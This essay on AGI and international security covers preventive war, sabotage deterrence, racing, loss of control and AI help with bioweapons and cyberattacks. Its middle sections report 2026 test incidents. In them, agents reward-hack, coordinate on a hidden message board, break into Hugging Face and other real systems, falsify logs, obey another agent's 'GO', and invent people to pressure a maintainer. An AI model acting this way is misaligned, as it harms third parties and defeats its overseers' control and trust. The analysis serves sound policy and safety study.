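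Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, answer that a threat may be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They suggest that people speculating about how superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon objects to this kind of argument because, if AGI can do anything physics allows, policymakers have little left to discuss except destroying AI research everywhere. The limits he describes are most convincing for AI of roughly human ability that has to work with existing sensors and factories, which is probably what governments would face first. They are less convincing for a superintelligence with decades' worth of new technology. He also accepts that an arsenal could become more vulnerable before its owner had adapted,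 and that measures to restore its security could themselves be dangerous.

### Why the prospect alone can start a war

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, argues that leaders' beliefs and expectations will matter more for stability than how close anyone is to AGI. A disarming strike may be unrealistic, but a government that thinks its rival will soon be capable of one has a motive for preventive war, which means attacking now because it expects to be weaker later. Such reasoning has precedents. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

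In a 1995 article, "Rationalist Explanations for War", Fearon showed how two rational governments can end up fighting although a deal would leave both better off. In a one-shot version, two states divide something worth 1, either by agreement or by a single war. Suppose that today each would win with a probability of 0.5, and that fighting costs each of them 0.1. Each then expects this much from war:

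(0.5 × 1) − 0.1 = 0.4

Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. Each can therefore expect 0.4 from war, so both do better with any division that gives each more than 0.4. Now suppose that one state, the builder, is about to have AGI, after which its rival's probability of winning would be only 0.3. The rival could then expect only 0.2 from war, and the builder would not need to offer it more than that. Because the rival expects 0.4 from fighting now and 0.2 from waiting, it attacks.

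The builder also gets only 0.4 from this war, so it would rather promise its rival 0.45 and keep 0.55. But the rival has no reason to believe the promise, because the builder can cut the offer to 0.2 once it has AGI. This is a commitment problem. The rival will stay at peace only if the builder can credibly promise it at least 0.4, perhaps by giving up the means to break its word.

The rival does not even have to be sure that AGI will shift the balance. Let p be the probability that it does, and suppose the rival would otherwise keep a share of 0.5. The expected value of waiting is then:

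0.2p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 − 0.3p

This is less than 0.4 whenever p is above one third. So a government could prefer to fight even if it thinks AGI will probably not change the balance of power.

Nuclear weapons change the result. If retaliation would leave the rival with 0.1 from a war today, the rival does better to wait and accept 0.2. If it can still retaliate after the builder has AGI, its share may not fall even that far. This is the best reason to doubt that China or the United States would attack the other over AGI. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers who have never seen superintelligence tend to dismiss it as science fiction, and that an attack might not stop the other side's programme. According to Mueller, China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use, in which case sabotage would be self-defeating.

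The United States was willing to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and his colleagues think a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself. Taiwan also makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and China and the United States might fight over the island for other reasons. Fearon considers a premeditated first strike unlikely and is more concerned about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. AGI seems more likely to make an existing quarrel worse than to cause a war by itself.

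### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to make use of these fears. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence, because it would be in danger whether or not the rival controlled the result, and that a state that expects sabotage has little reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

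Sabotage could begin with spying and move to covert damage, with bribed insiders or hackers quietly spoiling a model's training. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. In the bargaining example, sabotage gives the weaker state a third choice besides war and decline.

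Hendrycks and his co-authors think this arrangement is already the default, because data centres are too large to hide from missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars. They still want states to maintain the arrangement. They say governments should tell one another in advance which acts would provoke which response, put data centres far from cities, and develop better cyberattacks so that nobody has to resort to missiles. Governments should also permit inspections, so that rivals can distinguish an attempt to build superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. The model is the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their own missile defences to stay vulnerable deliberately.

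Sabotage of this kind has happened before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of German nuclear work in the Second World War, and American cyber sabotage in North Korea. None of those targets had an arsenal comparable with China's or America's, so the cases show that sabotage is possible but not that sabotage between great powers would stay limited. The paper also notes that a standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it.

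States may struggle to see enough of a rival's AI development. A large data centre shows up on satellite pictures, but a better training method may exist only as code on a few computers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect such methods to keep improving whatever happens to the biggest data centres, until developers no longer need those centres to make progress. The standoff could therefore slow AI development but not stop it. They also fear that a government could wrongly conclude that its rival is training a dangerous model in a particular building and fire missiles at it.

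It is also unclear what would justify an attack. A nuclear launch is a single, recognisable event, whereas AI improves bit by bit and there is no agreed test for AGI. Hendrycks and his co-authors most fear fully autonomous AI research, but AI may take over that research from people gradually, over many months. Before any attack, both governments would also have to believe that the technology is dangerous enough for the other to act. If one of them does not take superintelligence seriously, it may ignore the threat of sabotage and then regard an attack as unprovoked aggression.

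The danger of escalation depends partly on how well cyberattacks work. States have carried out relatively few cyberattacks with severe effects, even during wars, and AI may help companies fix the flaws that hackers exploit. If cyber sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left. Mueller observes that a covert attack lowers the immediate risk of war but is also hard to deter, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still do not reject deterrence, because a race could also escalate and they cannot tell which risk is greater. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves say that the standoff should not last for decades, so sabotage would at most give states time to reach a better arrangement.

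### What players did in RAND's exercises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises give some idea of how people might reason in such a crisis. Each lasts two hours and has ten to sixteen participants, whom RAND chooses for their professional experience and knowledge. They typically play senior members of the US National Security Council, receive intelligence reports in two rounds, and advise the president.

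RAND ran Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to this subject, six times. In the first round, players learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it called AGI and asked for government support. Players often recommended investment and looser energy rules, and they considered giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to judge the company's claim for itself.

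Predd and colleagues report that players in the exercises disagreed about how to respond to China. Those who worried mainly about falling behind wanted to hinder China's programme or speed up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players who believed that the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured the more aggressive responses, and would have bypassed normal government procedures to carry them out. This belief, which Fearon disputes, therefore made players willing to accept a less stable relationship with China.

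*Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another scenario, in which four groups of players faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI system. They learned in the second round that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, so a government that had already retaliated against China would have attacked the wrong party.

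These exercises are small and have few rounds, and the players' decisions put no real lives at risk. RAND scripted China's moves, so the exercises cannot show how a Chinese government would respond to American pressure. They are better evidence of what information officials would need than of how officials would act.

### Is the period before AGI the more dangerous one?

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, considers the long wait for AGI more dangerous than its arrival. She expects full AGI only in 15 to 30 years. Satellites can count missile silos, but progress in AI is mostly invisible to outsiders, so governments assume the worst about one another. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty led to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union. In her view, faster development would reduce the danger by shortening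 the wait, provided that rivals could follow one another's progress through published tests and the amount of computing power in use. AGI itself might then help governments forecast how the other side would react to a blockade or sanctions, so that fewer crises began with a misunderstanding.

Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, sees speed as the danger. Companies cut corners when they compete to be first, and the leading ones say in their policies that they may relax safeguards if others do. They sometimes used to hold back a finished model for months, but outside testers now get days or weeks. Cold War deterrence took years to stabilize, while the balance in AI could change within months, before governments agree on rules for a crisis. Brundage expects AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the ambiguous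 period that worries Kreps will be short whatever governments choose.

Kreps's remedy of greater openness works for wars that begin with a mistake. In the bargaining example, however, both states know exactly what AGI will do, and the rival attacks for that reason. Greater openness could even help the rival decide when to strike. Racing governments also have good reasons to hide their progress, and the faster they race, the less likely they are to be open.

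Kreps is probably right about when the danger is greatest, though not necessarily about how to reduce it, because a preventive attack makes most sense before AGI has been built. Mueller adds an exception, in which a state that already has AGI attacks its competitors to stay ahead.

### Should a state race to be first?

Official American language often treats the race as a fact. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The case for racing is more serious than the slogan. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose it, set out four assumptions behind it:

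1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. A state that controls AGI while its competitors do not can dominate them.
3. It matters greatly for a country's safety and prosperity which state that is.
4. Some other state is racing, or will.

If all four are true, a democracy that holds back may leave an authoritarian government able to dominate everyone else permanently. Supporters of racing can add that a benign AGI might cure diseases, so it would be better to have it sooner. They can also argue that researchers need advanced models to learn how to make them safe, so slowing AI down would also slow safety research.

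On these assumptions, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by acting selfishly, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list the payoffs as a supporter of racing might see them, then revise them in two places.

| What the two states do | Payoff to one's own state, as supporters of racing see it | Payoff after the revisions |
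|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Only one's own state races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the first column of payoffs, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the second, the payoff when both states race is lower because haste increases several dangers at once, including preventive war, nuclear instability and misuse. Better engineering would not remove all of them. A race also leaves less time for laws, treaties and safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because a lead may not bring dominance, since rivals can steal models, sabotage projects or stay close behind.

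Under the revised numbers, racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back, but racing is still better if the rival races, 1 against 0. A government that sees any chance of its rival racing, and thinks it cannot influence that chance, should therefore race. The case against racing also needs the claim, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make, that a state which races pushes its rival into racing too.

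Restraint can make sense without much trust in the rival, even if this influence is only partial. Suppose the rival is certain to race if one's own state does, so that racing has a payoff of 1. If the rival would still race with probability r when one's own state holds back, holding back has an expected payoff of 3(1 − r), which is more than 1 as long as r is below two thirds. The payoffs show only the order of the outcomes, so the two-thirds threshold should not guide policy. Restraint also has to be visible, because a rival that cannot see it will not respond to it.

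The evidence on China's intentions gives some support for restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no real race between states was under way, since governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies gave many models away. In October 2026, Rendall and his co-authors still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the story of a race between the United States and China began as a fiction, and that the actual race is mostly among American companies. But a secret Chinese programme might leave few traces, and competition among companies also encourages them to cut corners.

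Rendall's paper comes partly from the same team, so it develops the argument against racing rather than testing it independently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is less hopeful. It presents a mathematical model of a race in which a disaster would hit every player. In the model, players who fear coming second will race however large the disaster would be, because waiting does not protect them from a rival's mistakes. If that is right, warnings about catastrophe will not be enough to stop a race. The result depends on the assumption that the first state to reach AGI strips the second of its sovereignty, but a second state with a secure nuclear force could probably prevent that. A government can reduce its fear of coming second by making its submarines and launchers harder to find, which it can do without anyone else's agreement.

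Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also leave open the possibility that racing is a mistake even against a rival that is certain to race. If human extinction is much worse than domination by a foreign power, and two racing states are more likely to cause it than one, the payoff when both race could fall below 0, and holding back would be the better choice. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that governments would see it this way. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Dominance would also be less secure than such officials assume, because AI that improved fast enough to give one state dominance would be harder for that state to control.

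## Could armed forces lose control of general AI?

Operators still have control of an AI system that does something nobody asked for if they can stop it in time. If they cannot, the consequences range from trivial to irreversible, which is one reason survey estimates of the chance of losing control are hard to interpret.

### Degrees of lost control

Stix and colleagues place cases on two scales. Severity is how many people an event harms and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They divide the range into three degrees:

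- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction.

Other definitions of loss of control set different thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes losses that people might reverse, while the *International AI Safety Report* uses the term only for cases with no clear path to regaining control. Two officials could therefore agree on the facts of an incident but disagree about whether anyone had lost control.

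A commander needs something easier to measure. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article from October 2026, proposes that control has failed when the responsible people can no longer prevent, interrupt or contain an unauthorised action in the time the mission allows. Control therefore requires that:

time to detect + time to decide + time to deliver the order + time to confirm it worked < time until the harm is irreversible

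Armed forces could lose control of an AI agent even if nobody is careless and the agent does not resist, because stopping it can take too long. Suppose an agent in an enemy network will start deleting data in ten minutes, and some of the data belongs to a hospital. Stopping the agent takes twelve minutes: five for an alert, five for an officer to decide, one to deliver the order and one to confirm it. The hospital therefore loses its data.

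### How a machine comes to do what nobody wanted

Developers train AI agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scorer awards points, and training makes whatever earned points more likely next time. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want. For example, they may want software that works, while the scorer checks whether it passes certain tests. An agent that finds a way to pass the tests with useless software earns the same points as one that writes working software. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

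Some invented numbers show why the habit is hard to train away. Suppose a pass earns 1 point, and honest work passes 30% of the time, so it earns 0.3 on average. A shortcut passes 80% of the time, but the scorer catches it another 10% of the time and deducts a penalty, P. The shortcut's average is then:

0.8 − 0.1P

Training favours the shortcut unless the penalty is above 5 points. If the task is impossible, honest work earns nothing, and the penalty must be above 8 points. Developers can also award points for reporting that a task is impossible, which OpenAI now does more widely.

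The boat did no harm because it could only go round in circles. The same tendency becomes dangerous when an agent has access to networks, money or weapons. People have less time to intervene if the agent acts faster, and fewer people can notice the problem if its work is secret. An agent can do a great deal of damage pursuing a goal that somebody gave it, even if it lacks goals of its own, the stronger of JASON's two senses of autonomy.

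### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems, and intended most of the agents to work alone and without internet access. The set included 198 problems that none of its models had ever solved, and many of the 898 are impossible to solve by the permitted method.

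Agents stuck on such problems found a way to communicate and set up a message board. METR sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI's offices to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. On 11 July, agents began breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part. They ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

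Most of the agents had already found the answers to their problems by cheating. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had found the answers, so they carried out the attack to look for information about the scorer that would help them hide the cheating. The scorer did not check, and the attack did not improve their scores. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

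Many agents wrote that the attack was unethical or outside their task, but joined anyway. A few refused. One agent paused because the attack could do unauthorised harm, then went ahead when another agent, which had no authority to give such an order, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using an improvised message board, but the managers who handled an outage in early July did not understand what that meant. Their repairs happened to clear the board, and they restarted the tests. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, where they gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI later calculated that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team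 more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI restricted access to the main model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It also required monitoring whenever its more capable models are trained or tested with access to tools. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot, and possibly the last one.

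METR's inquiry was independent but limited. The investigators had six days on site, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had more material than they could read, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of their activity records, although every falsification the investigators found was a small test. Military investigators would face the same difficulty after an accident if the AI system could alter its own logs.

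### What other testers found

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that everything was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the internet connected.

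The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a booby-trapped software package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. It published the package, and fifteen real systems ran it. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Three cases are too few to show that newer models behave better.

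The earliest of these incidents happened in April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations, and the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions a temporary halt in training.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar surprise in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Faulty instructions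 made some of the exercises look impossible, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve them properly. AISI ended the tests within an hour of the first alert, three days after the behaviour had begun, and found no resulting harm.

Google had a case too in May, when a Gemini model broke into three companies' systems from a badly configured test environment, according to Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*, which also lists an OpenAI research agent that got into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June. Eurasia Review reports that in October Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by Claude, several of them during regular work. One agent had submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic said the effects were minimal.

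### What carries over to armed forces

All the serious cases came from tests, and most of the tests ran without the safeguards that protect the public. That is a good reason not to expect an office chatbot to start hacking companies. It is a weaker reason for confidence in military cyber operations, because an army that wants AI to hack its enemies will have to remove the filters that stop it from hacking.

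*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes internal documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, a US Army Cyber Command programme for AI agents that would move through an adversary's computer systems and "neutralize" targets, which can mean disabling or deleting them. According to РБК-Украина's *Потеря контроля*, a Ukrainian account of the same documents, the Army wants these agents to work with minimal human supervision, copy themselves, and delete themselves afterwards without leaving traces. If the agents leave no traces, investigators will struggle to establish whether they stayed within their orders. The programme is at an early stage, and the documents are requirements for contractors, so the finished system may give the agents less freedom.

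David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous". Some of the agents in July stopped because they recognised an attack as wrong, but an offensive military agent is meant to attack. Its developers must therefore teach it a finer distinction, between the networks it may attack and all the others. Because networks connect to one another, an agent looking for a route to a military target might also pass through a hospital or a water company and disable it on the way.

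Enemies will also attack the AI system itself. They can feed it false data, steal its operators' access codes, or plant instructions where it will read them. The agent that obeyed "GO" from a stranger shows how well such attacks might work. Testing in peacetime gives only partial protection, because a competent enemy will save its best methods for a war.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about more severe losses of control. No agent had access to weapons, and people regained control each time. Anthropic saw no sign that a model in its runs was pursuing its own goal. By the standard of Stix and colleagues, these cases look like deviations, or at most the beginnings of something worse. But OpenAI did lose control if the test is whether people act in time, because its agents had finished attacking Hugging Face before anyone at the company tried to stop them.

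The incidents do not provide a usable failure rate either. Anthropic found unauthorised access in about 1 in 23,500 runs, and AISI found unauthorised actions in about 1 in 12. An armed force carrying out 10,000 operations would expect less than one failure at Anthropic's rate and about 800 at AISI's. The two organisations used different tests and counted different things. Even within AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, so a rate measured on one model may not apply to its successor.

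### Is control ordinary engineering?

People who think so can use much of the same evidence. When OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers want. It thinks that clearly telling its models which systems were off limits would probably have kept them off the internet. Engineers have made aircraft and reactors much safer by investigating accidents and adding independent safeguards, and sceptics see no reason why AI should be different.

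Sceptics can also argue that armed forces will not field weapons they cannot trust. A commander has little use for a weapon that may disable friendly networks, and will have to answer for the damage. Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected the developers of publicising the 2026 incidents to show off their products. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with AISI's case, which a government body discovered through its own monitoring.

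The usual reply is that competition can make armed forces field systems they do not fully trust. Suppose one state's officers take ten minutes to approve each cyber operation, while its rival's AI agents act within seconds. The first state may lose its network before anyone approves a response, so it drops the approval step. Its rival then has no reason to slow down, and neither state can safely bring back human approval unless the other does too. Each decision may be sensible given what the other side is doing, but both states end up relying on agents that neither would have chosen to trust.

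There is some evidence of haste. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has put up posters telling its staff to use AI and that its GenAI.mil service has reached 1.5 million users. Using a chatbot for paperwork is very different from letting it control a weapon, so this mainly shows that the Pentagon can adopt AI quickly when it wants to. OpenAI's conduct is more worrying. The company had strong reasons not to break into Hugging Face, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it failed to act on several warnings.

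Engineering may also become harder as models improve. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. AISI interviewed 25 experts for a separate report in May and concluded that the foundations of today's oversight are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. Unlike an aircraft, an agent trained to earn points may look for ways around its safety systems whenever they keep it from getting a high score.

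Stix and colleagues go further and argue that society is very unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. They expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems ever wider permissions, until even a well-aligned system could cause a disaster by malfunctioning. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but its conclusion depends heavily on the unlimited time span. A danger with a constant 1% chance of occurring each year has a 63% chance of occurring within a century, but at 0.01% a year the chance is only 1%. Stix and colleagues do not estimate the probability, so a defence ministry cannot judge from their argument how urgent the problem is.

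### Could it end in human extinction?

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the extreme case. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, co-author Michael Vermeer explains that the team asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They looked for ways to leave no survivors, so a catastrophe that killed most people did not count.

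| Route | Could it kill everyone? | Why it would be difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | People are too numerous and too widely spread, even if all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads exploded |
| Engineered pathogens | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too |
| Deliberate heating of the atmosphere (a form of geoengineering) | Plausibly | The AI would need to have a few hundred million tonnes of very strong greenhouse gases made without anyone stopping it |

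Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that none of this could happen by accident. An AI system would need to have extinction as its objective and control the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants. It would also have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without human maintenance long enough to deal with the survivors. But they thought people could build a system that met all these conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

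The Existential Risk Observatory objects that killing a population is easy once someone has control over it, as past genocides show. An AI system with permanent control could also take centuries to kill the people who survived a single plague. This is a fair criticism of any study that treats extinction as a single attack. But it assumes that the AI system has already defeated every government completely and permanently, which is the step that most needs an argument.

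The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that RAND's researchers thought AI could still cause considerable devastation short of extinction if people programmed it to do so, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions. This finding is more relevant to armed forces than the one about extinction, because they might well do all three when they build a weapon. The system would not need to gain access by deception or outlive the people who maintain it.

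## Could general AI put mass violence within reach of a few people?

AI that does exactly what its user wants can still be dangerous. Large-scale killing has usually required many people, including scientists to make the weapons and soldiers to follow the orders, and any of them might refuse or reveal the plan. General AI might let a terrorist make such weapons without scientists, or let a president carry out the killing without soldiers.

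### Why biological attacks are rare

The most obvious reason mass attacks are rare is that few people want to commit one. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* adds that those who do rarely have the expertise and resources. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, says in TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* that lack of expertise is a major reason past attempts failed. AGI could supply that expertise, acting as what Mitre called a "malicious mentor".

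Even if each attacker is very unlikely to succeed, the total risk can be high if many people try. Suppose 1,000 people try over a decade, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one successful attack is about 1%. If AI led ten times as many people to try and made each of them ten times as likely to succeed, the chance would be about 63%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good figures for how many people would try or how likely each would be to succeed.

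Knowledge is only one of the obstacles, as Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, explains.

| Stage | What mainly holds a novice back | What AI could ease |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Knowledge | Most of it, by finding and connecting published research |
| Obtaining materials and equipment | Money and access | Advice, but AI cannot provide the goods |
| Laboratory work | Practised skill, and working out why an experiment failed | Some troubleshooting, but little of the handwork |
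| Production, testing and use | Skill, equipment and engineering | Some advice, but little of the physical work |

All of these stages have to succeed. In Olvera's example, a plan with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, succeeds less than 1% of the time. If AI raised the chance of one step to 90%, the plan would still succeed only 1.4% of the time.

### What happened in a real laboratory

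Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps with the laboratory stage. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without their usual filters for dangerous requests, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

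Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. At growing cells, 68.8% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, but this gap narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further before failing. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might slightly hinder novices or more than double their chances.

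Because so few people finished, the main result is only weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to join the tasks into one project, so the trial cannot show whether a novice could do all this alone.

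Participants used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, which are now well behind the best models. Better models might not help much if the AI users failed mainly because they lacked skills that people learn only by practice. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, which fits that explanation. But Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* reports that SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Better models could correct those errors.

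AI already helps novices far more with biology problems on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. AI alone often did even better, so the novices were not using its full ability. On a difficult virology troubleshooting test, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices may get closer to the models' own scores as models need less skilful questioning, but they will still have to do the experiments by hand.

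The British government is more definite than Hong and colleagues that AI gives practical help. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, states that AI is helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously beyond them, but it gives no figures. Both could be right if AI helps novices with single procedures but seldom helps them complete a whole sequence.

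Even modest help from AI could matter if it applied to every step. If AI multiplied the chance of success at each of Olvera's seven steps by 1.42, Hong and colleagues' central estimate, the plan would work about 9% of the time, nearly twelve times as often as without AI. The estimate is too uncertain to make this a forecast, and AI cannot supply materials. Still, the calculation shows that a long sequence protects people only if some steps remain hard even with AI's help.

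Governments can try to keep biological weapons hard to make. The United States, for example, has introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND's researchers warn that no single safeguard is enough and recommend combining limits on access with screening and detection of misuse. The same article reports that genome models from Stanford University and the Arc Institute helped design 16 working viruses that infect only bacteria. The work still suggests that AI could also help trained biologists who turn to terrorism and would not need a mentor in the laboratory.

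### What AI companies have concluded

AI companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. The companies were judging their own products, and failing to rule out a danger is much weaker evidence than finding one. Hindustan Times reports that written tests like the virology test influenced the decisions.

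The laboratory trial suggests that such tests overstate how much practical help a novice gets. The companies' precautions can still be reasonable, because the first proof of the danger might be an attack. But their decisions are not independent evidence that novices can now make biological weapons.

In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information that could be used dangerously, despite the models' safeguards. AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, although finding a general method took several hours for one newer model, compared with minutes for its predecessor.

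### Cyber attacks

Cyber attackers face fewer physical obstacles because most of their work happens in software. AISI measures the longest tasks a model can complete reliably, based on how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that newer models then did much better than even the faster trend predicted.

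AISI tests AI models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. It also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs machinery, in three of ten attempts.

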